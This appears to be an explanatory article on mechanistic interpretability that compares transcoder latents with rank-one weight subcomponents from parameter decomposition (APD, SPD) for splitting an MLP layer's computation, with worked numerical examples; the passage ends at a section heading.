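# Transcoder latents and rank-one weight subcomponents: two ways to split the computation of an MLP

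## Background: what an MLP layer computes and why it is hard to split into parts

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained network carries out by studying the numbers inside it. To do this for an MLP layer, they need pieces of the layer small enough to study one at a time, and two methods provide them. A transcoder replaces the layer with a wider one whose units, called latents, are active only a few at a time. A parameter decomposition keeps the layer and writes each of its weight matrices as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents.

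### The layer and its neurons

An MLP layer takes in a vector x and returns a vector y:

y = W_out s(W_in x + b)

W_in is the input matrix, W_out is the output matrix, and b is a vector of constants called the bias. The activation function s acts on each entry of its argument separately. Many models also add a vector at the end, which needs no splitting because it is the same for every input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and decomposed a small language model with four blocks and about 67 million parameters. Its x has 768 entries. W_in has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so W_in x + b has 3,072 entries. W_out has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so the layer's output has 768 entries again. Each matrix holds about 2.4 million numbers. The four MLP layers together hold about 19 million of the model's roughly 28 million parameters outside the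 embedding, the table that turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, give a similar share, two-thirds, for transformers in general.

The vector x comes from the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this total as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, usually after a normalisation step has rescaled it, and writes to the stream by adding its output. The stream's 768 coordinates have no special standing, because the model would behave exactly as before if we rotated the stream and rotated every matrix that touches it to match. Directions in the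 stream therefore carry the meaning, and there is no reason to expect them to line up with the coordinates.

Each of the 3,072 entries in the middle of the layer is a neuron. Neuron i owns one row of W_in, written w_i here, one entry b_i of the bias and one column of W_out, written o_i. The formula for the layer is then a sum over neurons:

y = Σ_i s(w_i · x + b_i) o_i

The dot product w_i · x measures how far x points along w_i. The activation function turns that number into the neuron's activation, and the layer adds o_i, multiplied by this activation, to its output. So a neuron has a read direction, w_i, and a write direction, o_i. Geva and colleagues call w_i the key and o_i the value.

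Without s, the layer's two matrices would multiply out into a single 768-by-768 matrix. The simplest common choice for s is ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined as z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The two functions nearly agree far from zero (at z = 3, ReLU gives 3 and GELU gives 2.996) but differ near it. At z = 1, ReLU gives 1 and GELU gives 0.84; at z = −1, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives −0.16. GELU is also curved everywhere, whereas ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU neuron therefore outputs exactly zero on many inputs, while a GELU neuron almost never does.

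A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero when it is inactive, but that still leaves many active neurons to account for. In a model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, Geva and colleagues found that 10% to 50% were active on a typical input, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons per layer for each token.

### Why single neurons often fail as units

Neurons are still the obvious first candidate for the parts. Because s acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special in a way the residual stream's axes are not. Training therefore somewhat favors putting one meaningful property on each neuron axis. Researchers call such a property a feature. Examples include the text being in Korean or the current word ending a date.

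The incentive is often too weak. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model with 512 neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Geva and colleagues had earlier found something milder. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 inputs that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons, and the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, though some of those may be variants of one theme. A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of explanation because knowing that it is active isn't enough to tell which of its several properties is present.

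The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

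An idealised pentagon of feature directions shows why it matters that features are rare. Suppose the network represents a set of present features as the sum of their directions, and reads off each feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when only feature 1 is present | Reading when features 1 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
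| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours show false readings of 0.31. Subtracting slightly more than 0.31 before applying a ReLU removes them and keeps feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the strongest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent, and only feature 2 would remain after the same subtraction and ReLU. The packing works as long as such collisions are rare. The table also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the two axes are two neurons, the first is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, and the second for features 2 and 3.

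Fitting more features than axes into a space is easier in high dimensions than in two. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space of 768 or 3,072 dimensions has room for far more features than axes, though the features interfere slightly with one another.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training for prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there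 is no superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the warning and adds that methods designed to undo superposition can return interpretable features even when there was no superposition.

Recent work has also strengthened the case for using neurons as the parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B when every other unit is held at its average value. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons. Using the activations before W_out instead shrank the set about a hundredfold, and with a better method for scoring each unit's contribution, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski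 (2026) found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations are included. They also found that neurons miss narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the unit that best predicted the phrase and checked whether its strongest activation fell on that phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and in almost none for neurons. Neurons therefore seem adequate for strong activations and broad tasks, but interpreting the rest of what the layer does requires other parts.

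### Rank-one matrices

Both methods build each piece from a pair of directions. The simplest such object is a rank-one matrix, the product U V^T of a column vector U and a row vector V^T. Multiplying x by this matrix gives (V · x) U, which is U scaled by the dot product of V and x. V is the read direction and U is the write direction.

If V = (1, 2) and U = (3, 1), the matrix U V^T has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). For x = (2, 1), the dot product with V is 4, so the output is 4 times (3, 1), or (12, 4). Multiplying x by the rows gives the same result, since 3·2 + 6·1 = 12 and 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. For x = (2, −1), the dot product is 0, so the output is zero. The output is always a multiple of U, and x affects it only through its dot product with V.

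Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of a piece that reads and writes along (1, 0) and a piece that reads and writes along (0, 1). It is also the sum of the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which read and write along the two diagonals. W_in, a 3,072-by-768 matrix, can likewise be split in infinitely many ways. One is neuron by neuron, with each piece reading along w_i and writing only to neuron i, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. A method that divides weights therefore needs a further criterion to choose a split.

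### Two strategies

One strategy is to train a new function to imitate the layer, without splitting up the layer's own weights. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a wide layer of ReLU units, called latents, to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, under a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Each latent reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another, as a neuron does, but there are many more latents than neurons and few are active at once. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its write direction with the later one's read direction, and this dot product is the same on every input. In the original layer, one feature affects another through many neurons, each with a slope that depends on the input, so an effect found in one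 sentence may not hold in the next. Some questions about a transcoder can be answered from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues compared its read direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of European and mostly Polish surnames.

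The other strategy divides the model's existing weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix of their model as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, which they train so that on any given input the model needs only a few of them to produce its usual output. They object that a transcoder is a fitted function with a different form from the network, which makes it hard to relate an account in terms of latents to the parameters and activation functions that do the computing. If the pieces are parts of the actual weights, an interpreter can hope to change the model's behaviour predictably by editing them, and to foresee how it will act on kinds of text that nobody examined. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand a part of their model involved in predicting emotions. The drawback is that this strategy leaves the layer's activation function in place. A subcomponent of W_in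 writes to the neurons, and its effect on the layer's output still depends on the GELU and on W_out.

Applied to the same layer, each strategy yields a list of pieces, each with a read direction and a write direction, and few of them are in use at a time. The question is whether the two lists match. If the layer's computation has natural parts, two sound methods should find the same ones, and where the lists differ, at least one of them reflects the method as well as the model. But Bushnaq and colleagues, who also trained transcoders on their own model, found no straightforward way to compare a latent with a subcomponent like for like, because a latent spans the whole layer, from residual stream to residual stream, while a subcomponent belongs to one of the layer's two matrices.

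## Transcoder latents: how they are defined and trained

A transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer it imitates, with more units in the middle. It computes a vector of latent activations z from the layer's input x, and from z a prediction ŷ of the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 latents per layer, which is 32 times the width of the stream and eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

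Each latent owns one row of W_enc, written e, one entry of b_enc, written b, and one column of W_dec, written d. Its contribution to the prediction is

ReLU(e · x + b) d

The encoder row e is the latent's read direction, and the decoder column d is its write direction. When b is negative, the latent stays at zero until e · x exceeds the threshold −b. Above the threshold, the latent contributes the rank-one matrix d e^T applied to x, plus the constant vector b d. The transcoder's prediction is the sum of all the latents' contributions plus b_dec, just as the layer's output is a sum over neurons.

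### One forward pass

Take a transcoder with three latents, two-dimensional inputs and outputs, and b_dec = (0.5, 0).

| Latent | e | b | d | Activation at x = (2, 1) | Contribution | Activation at x = (1, 3) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 2) | 1.5 | (0, 3) | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | (2, −1) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

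At x = (2, 1), the dot product of x with latent 1's read direction is 2. Adding the bias gives an activation of 1.5, so latent 1 contributes 1.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 3). For latent 2, the dot product is 1, which is below its threshold of 2, so it contributes nothing. For latent 3, the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 and the activation is 0.5. Adding the contributions to b_dec gives ŷ = (1.5, 2.5). At x = (1, 3), latents 1 and 2 are active instead, and ŷ = (1.5, 2). L0, the number of active latents, is 2 in both cases.

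### The loss

To train a transcoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out at every token. They then adjust the transcoder's parameters to reduce a loss, leaving the language model alone. Dunefsky and colleagues used

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

where y is the layer's true output. The first term is the squared output error. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. If the true output at x = (2, 1) were (1.6, 2.3), the squared error would be 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The activations sum to 2, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.02 and the loss is 0.07.

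The older sparse autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder architecture as a transcoder and a similar loss, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. It therefore splits up a vector that the model has already computed, while a transcoder splits up the computation that turns one vector into another. Most work on sparsity rules was done on sparse autoencoders and carries over to transcoders because of the shared architecture.

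The penalty on the sum of activations, known as the L1 penalty, is a substitute for a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. That number stays constant under small changes to the parameters, so it provides no useful gradient for training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) points out that the L1 penalty also pushes down the activations of latents that should be active. Suppose a single latent with activation z and a write direction of length 1 should contribute an amount a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the activation is λ/2 too small. Training can also halve a latent's penalty without changing its contribution, by halving e and b and doubling d. Bricken and colleagues prevented this in their sparse autoencoders by fixing the length of every write direction at 1.

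### Fixing the number of active latents

A TopK transcoder doesn't use the sparsity penalty. It computes W_enc x + b_enc, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher controls L0 directly by choosing k. With k = 1, the example transcoder would keep only latent 1 at x = (2, 1) and predict (0.5, 3).

TopK keeps the same number of latents active on every input, however complicated the input is. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, fixes only the average number per input. It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. Suppose k = 2 and a transcoder's four latents have activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one input and 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first input and 2 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on the first and only 2 on the second.

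This makes an activation depend on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward when studying a single sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold, the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This is a special case of JumpReLU, an activation function that returns z when z exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Here all latents share one θ, whereas in an ordinary JumpReLU network each latent learns its own. A JumpReLU latent's activation jumps from zero to at least θ, while a ReLU latent's activation grows gradually from zero.

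Bussmann and colleagues tested the rules on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than TopK on both models. It used one latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's next-token predictions only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art for sparse autoencoders.

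Selecting latents by size can leave some permanently unused, because a latent that is never among the largest receives no gradient. For TopK and BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues add a small extra loss that trains these dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones.

The choice of rule also affects how a latent is defined. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent's contribution depends on x only through e · x. Under TopK, it also depends on the other latents' values, so a latent with the same e · x on two inputs can be active on one and inactive on the other, where k other latents have higher values. Converting BatchTopK to a fixed threshold removes this dependence on other latents.

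### What the definition leaves free

The researcher chooses the width, or number of latents, and the loss does not determine a correct one. Google released transcoders for its Gemma 3 models with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents per layer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanies the release, suggests the smaller width for tracing circuits because the larger can require a very large amount of computation. A feature that one latent covers at a small width may split among several at a larger one.

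The definition also doesn't require the latents to be related to the layer's weights. The loss contains x and y but neither W_in nor W_out. We can change the weights without changing the function the layer computes, for example by doubling a ReLU neuron's read direction and bias and halving its write direction, or by reordering the neurons. The transcoder's training data would then stay the same. A latent may still copy a neuron, but only because doing so predicts the output well. Even two layers that compute different functions produce the same training data if they differ only on inputs that never arise from the training text.

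### Connections that do not depend on the input

In return, a transcoder gives latents in different layers the fixed connections mentioned earlier, which follow from the way the residual stream adds up the outputs of its layers. Let a latent in a later layer have read direction e′. Before its threshold applies, its activation is e′ · x′ plus a bias, where x′ is the later layer's input. Ignoring normalisation for the moment, x′ is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If a transcoder stands in for one of those earlier MLP layers, that layer has added the sum of z_i d_i over its latents, plus a constant. The share of the later latent's reading that comes from latent i is therefore

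z_i (d_i · e′)

Only z_i changes from input to input. Suppose the three latents in the table belong to the earlier layer and e′ = (1, 1). The fixed connections are then 2, 2 and 1. At x = (2, 1), latent 1 contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and latent 3 contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. At x = (1, 3), latent 1 contributes 1 and latent 2 contributes 2.

The original MLP layer allows no such split between a fixed part and a varying one. A small step along a direction d in its input changes the reading along e′ in its output by

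Σ_k s′(w_k · x + b_k) (w_k · d) (o_k · e′)

for each unit of step, where the sum runs over neurons and s′ is the slope of the activation function. The slopes depend on x. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one sentence might show that a sparse-autoencoder latent for Polish surnames activates another latent after the layer, but not whether it always does so. In a transcoder, the nonlinearity sits inside each latent, and between latents in different layers there is only addition.

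A contribution through the fixed connection reaches the later latent's output only if that latent is active, and the transcoder must approximate the earlier layer well. Normalisation also rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor on the given input and treat it as a constant. Attention is a larger complication, because a head that carries information from one token to another multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by an attention score that depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues take these scores as given, so their method can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends transcoders to an image-generating model, likewise distinguishes connections along paths through MLP layers alone, which are fixed, from those along paths through attention,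 which hold for only one prompt at a time.

### The experiments of 2024

Other researchers had proposed transcoders before Dunefsky and colleagues' 2024 paper but had not explored them in detail. The paper's experiments used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Training used 60 million tokens of web text and took 30 minutes to 3.5 hours per transcoder on one GPU.

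Dunefsky and colleagues first checked whether transcoders were worse than sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer's output. They replaced the layer's output with each method's approximation and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose. At equal sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. But the comparison somewhat favours transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods.

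They also rated 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random sparse autoencoder latents from one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the sparse autoencoder, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. With samples this small, the two are about equal. The difference was larger among the interpretable latents, where 16 from the sparse autoencoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder.

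A harder test was to work out what a latent does without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this with latent 355 in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, following the strongest connections back from one activation. The connections led to latents for semicolons at the current token and to latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that latent 355 responds to semicolons inside citations. When they then looked at the text, the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence that the connections carry real information, although it comes from a handful of latents.

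Finally, Dunefsky and colleagues studied a behaviour that earlier researchers had traced to individual neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a two-digit ending above 37. In the MLP layer most involved, the important latents respond to years in a certain range and raise the probability of later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked latents and neurons by how much each varied over 100 such prompts, and kept only the top few. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raises the probability of all the year endings about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

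### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders since 2025

Each transcoder described so far imitates one MLP layer and is called a per-layer transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its latents still reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate write direction for the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for a given layer is the sum of what the latents at that layer and all earlier ones write to it, and training fits all layers together.

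*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that when a model keeps a feature going over many layers, per-layer transcoders tend to learn a new version of it at each one. A cross-layer transcoder removes this repetition. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in layer 1. For one example prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. For another, the share of influence on the output that Ameisen and colleagues could trace back to the input tokens, rather than to transcoder error, was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with the cross-layer one.

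But a shorter path is only an improvement if the model itself uses it. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer latents also showed Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version hid. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if this reinforcement happens in the original model, their transcoder misdescribes it. A per-layer latent represents something that happens within one MLP layer, so it is the natural counterpart to a piece of that layer's weights.

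Cross-layer transcoders also have many parameters and take a lot of compute to train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the number of parameters as (r D²/2)(L² + 3L), for L layers, a stream of D dimensions and r latents per layer for each dimension. It also cites an estimate of about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors to train a set for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 1.7 billion parameters when r = 32. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would need about 450 million, and the difference grows with the number of layers.

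Researchers mostly use both kinds to build attribution graphs, which show how active latents led to a particular output on a particular prompt. To make a graph, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, and add the transcoder's error back at every layer. The result reproduces the original activations exactly, but only for that prompt. Without these steps, the match is much looser, and when their largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million latents in all, replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

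The fixed connections were hard to interpret at this scale. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, and many of the strongest link latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a latent that promotes names of games, many of the largest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often the two latents are active together made the largest connections more sensible. But the weights then depend on a sample of text, and the method tends to miss cases where one latent stops another from activating. Looking only at a narrow task worked better. Among latents active on two-number additions, most connections made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed latents that promote numbers ending in 5. Identifying which of the fixed connections matter therefore still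 requires information about inputs.

Published tools have since made the method more widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs for openly available models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These transcoders have an added linear path from input to output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to models that take images as well as text.

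### Removing a latent

Researchers usually test what a latent does by changing its activation and observing the model's output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to study sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the likely next word is "accountant". They found that latents for the planned word were already active before the article. Where "an" was right, setting these latents to zero made it less likely on prompts that Qwen-3 models had completed correctly, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely on prompts that the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a", the more common article, was right.

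In the three-latent example, setting latent 3 to zero at x = (2, 1) changes the transcoder's prediction from (1.5, 2.5) to (0.5, 3). To make the same change in the original model, we would subtract latent 3's contribution, (1, −0.5), from the layer's true output, (1.6, 2.3), and pass on (0.6, 2.8). W_in and W_out would still compute (1.6, 2.3), because we would be changing the layer's output and not its weights. We could also remove the latent on all inputs by setting its decoder column to zero, but that column is a parameter of the transcoder, not of the model. The definition does not specify an edit to W_in or W_out that would have the same effect.

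Researchers therefore have to measure the effects of removing a latent. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the original model and in their prompt-specific replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They also note that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's and could fail on other kinds of text.

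## Rank-one weight subcomponents: how they are defined and trained

A parameter decomposition starts from the model's own weights, so removing a piece is always an edit to the model. The decomposition writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_c^T + Δ

Each term U_c V_c^T is a subcomponent, which takes the dot product of its input with V_c and multiplies U_c by the result. The residual component Δ is W minus the sum of the learned subcomponents. To remove a subcomponent, we subtract it from W and run the model with the new matrix.

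On an input x, a subcomponent of W_in adds (V_c · x) U_c to what the neurons receive. It has no threshold, so it adds something whenever V_c · x is not exactly zero. The term "not in use" therefore needs a separate definition for subcomponents.

### Why the sum does not determine the pieces

If the write directions are the columns of a matrix U and the read directions are the columns of a matrix V, then W = U V^T when Δ is zero. For any invertible matrix M, (U M)(M⁻¹V^T) also equals W, so re-mixing the directions this way gives a different set of rank-one pieces with the same sum. There is plenty of room for such re-mixing. For each input matrix of their four-block language model, Bushnaq and colleagues provide 3,072 subcomponents with 3,840 numbers each, or about 11.8 million numbers in total, while the matrix itself has only 2.4 million.

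The best-known way to choose among these sums is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It requires the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the write directions too. This determines the pieces, except where two have the same size. But the choice depends only on W, not on which inputs occur or what the rest of the network does with the result. The SVD also yields no more pieces than the rank of W, which is at most 768 here.

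The pentagon of feature directions from the background section shows what can go wrong. Take a matrix with five inputs, one for each feature, and two outputs, whose columns are the five directions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The two rows are perpendicular, so splitting the matrix by rows is a valid SVD. When only feature 2 is present, the output should be (0.31, 0.95), and producing it takes both pieces. Splitting by columns gives five pieces, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction, so feature 2 needs only one piece. Both splits add up exactly to the matrix, but the column split gives a shorter description of what happens on each input. An SVD can't produce the column split, because the matrix has rank 2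 and its SVD therefore has only two nonzero pieces. This is why parameter decompositions allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns.

### Four conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set four conditions. The pieces must sum to the model's weights, and as few of them as possible should be needed on any given input. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. Each piece should also be simple.

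Splitting a layer into individual neurons meets the first condition but does badly on the second, because many neurons are active at once. Treating the whole network as a single piece meets the first three and fails only the simplicity condition.

The third condition, which Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, is the strictest. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both are necessary under this condition.

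The condition also excludes pieces that the model does not contain. Suppose the matrix is the two-by-two identity, and inputs point along (1, 0), (0, 1) or the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). One piece per coordinate is enough, though the diagonal input needs both. If we add a third piece that reads and writes along the diagonal, and let Δ cancel it so that the sum is still the identity, each input appears to need just one piece, since that piece alone gives the right output. But if we remove only Δ on the diagonal input, the output is (1.41, 1.41), twice the correct value, because the two coordinate pieces that were supposed to be irrelevant there still contribute.

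Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version, with one made-up component for every text in the training data and a final component that makes them all sum to the original weights. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text, so the decomposition is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the model works. This decomposition fails if the output must stay the same when unneeded components are removed in any combination. That requirement also means that if one set of components accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for it on a second, the two sets together should work on both.

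### The first method

In early 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They assumed that a network's mechanisms are vectors in parameter space that add up to its weights. This assumption, called weight linearity, may not hold for every network. APD looks for the decomposition that gives the shortest description of what the network uses on each input.

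APD splits a network into parameter components that each have a value for every weight in every layer, rather than into rank-one subcomponents. Training involves two passes through the network. The first calculates gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. The second uses only the sum of the components with the largest estimates (the active components), and one loss trains these to match the original output. A second loss trains all the components to sum to the original weights, and a third penalises the singular values of the active components to keep their rank low.

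APD recovered the already known mechanisms of three small networks, up to small errors. One of these networks was the superposition model with five features in two dimensions. But APD was hard to use on larger networks, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) explains why.

The most basic problem was memory, since each component takes up as much space as the network. For the four-block language model, 38,912 such components would contain about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with about 121 million for the same number of rank-one subcomponents.

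APD also requires the researcher to choose in advance how many components are active on average, and it found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients can be misleading because they measure the effect of a tiny change, not of removing a component. The penalty on singular values also shrinks the components, which conflicts with the requirement that they sum to the weights. In the superposition model, the recovered directions were about 10% too short.

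### Causal importance and masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the method of the June paper, replaces the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents and the gradient estimates with a quantity called causal importance. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. We should be able to multiply the subcomponent by any factor from g to 1 at that position without changing the model's output. This means we can remove it entirely if g is 0, scale it down by up to 5% if g is 0.95, and must leave it in full if g is 1.

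To test whether a set of values for g is right, training scales each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. However r is chosen, m lies between g and 1:

| Causal importance g | Mask when r = 0 | Mask when r = 0.5 | Mask when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The masked matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_c^T, and an MLP layer then computes W_out′ s(W_in′ x + b). The values of g and r can differ from one token to the next, so the matrices can too. The values of g are correct if the output stays the same for every possible choice of r.

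Measuring g directly would require testing a vast number of combinations of removals on every text, so researchers train a second network to predict it. SPD uses a tiny network for each subcomponent, and each network receives only the dot product of V_c with the incoming vector. Bushnaq and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that this was too little information. A subcomponent may respond strongly to an input and still not matter if a later layer suppresses its effect.

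For the language model of 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues computed causal importances with a single eight-layer transformer. At each position, it receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices (27,648 numbers) and returns 38,912 causal importances. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens in the text. The dimensions they give imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

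A predictor of that size could perform some of the model's computation itself if its outputs served directly as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on such masks gives almost perfect reconstruction without the subcomponents capturing any more of the model's computation. Using r prevents this because the predictor then sets only the lowest value a mask may take, so it can't ensure that an unneeded subcomponent is absent.

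### Random masks

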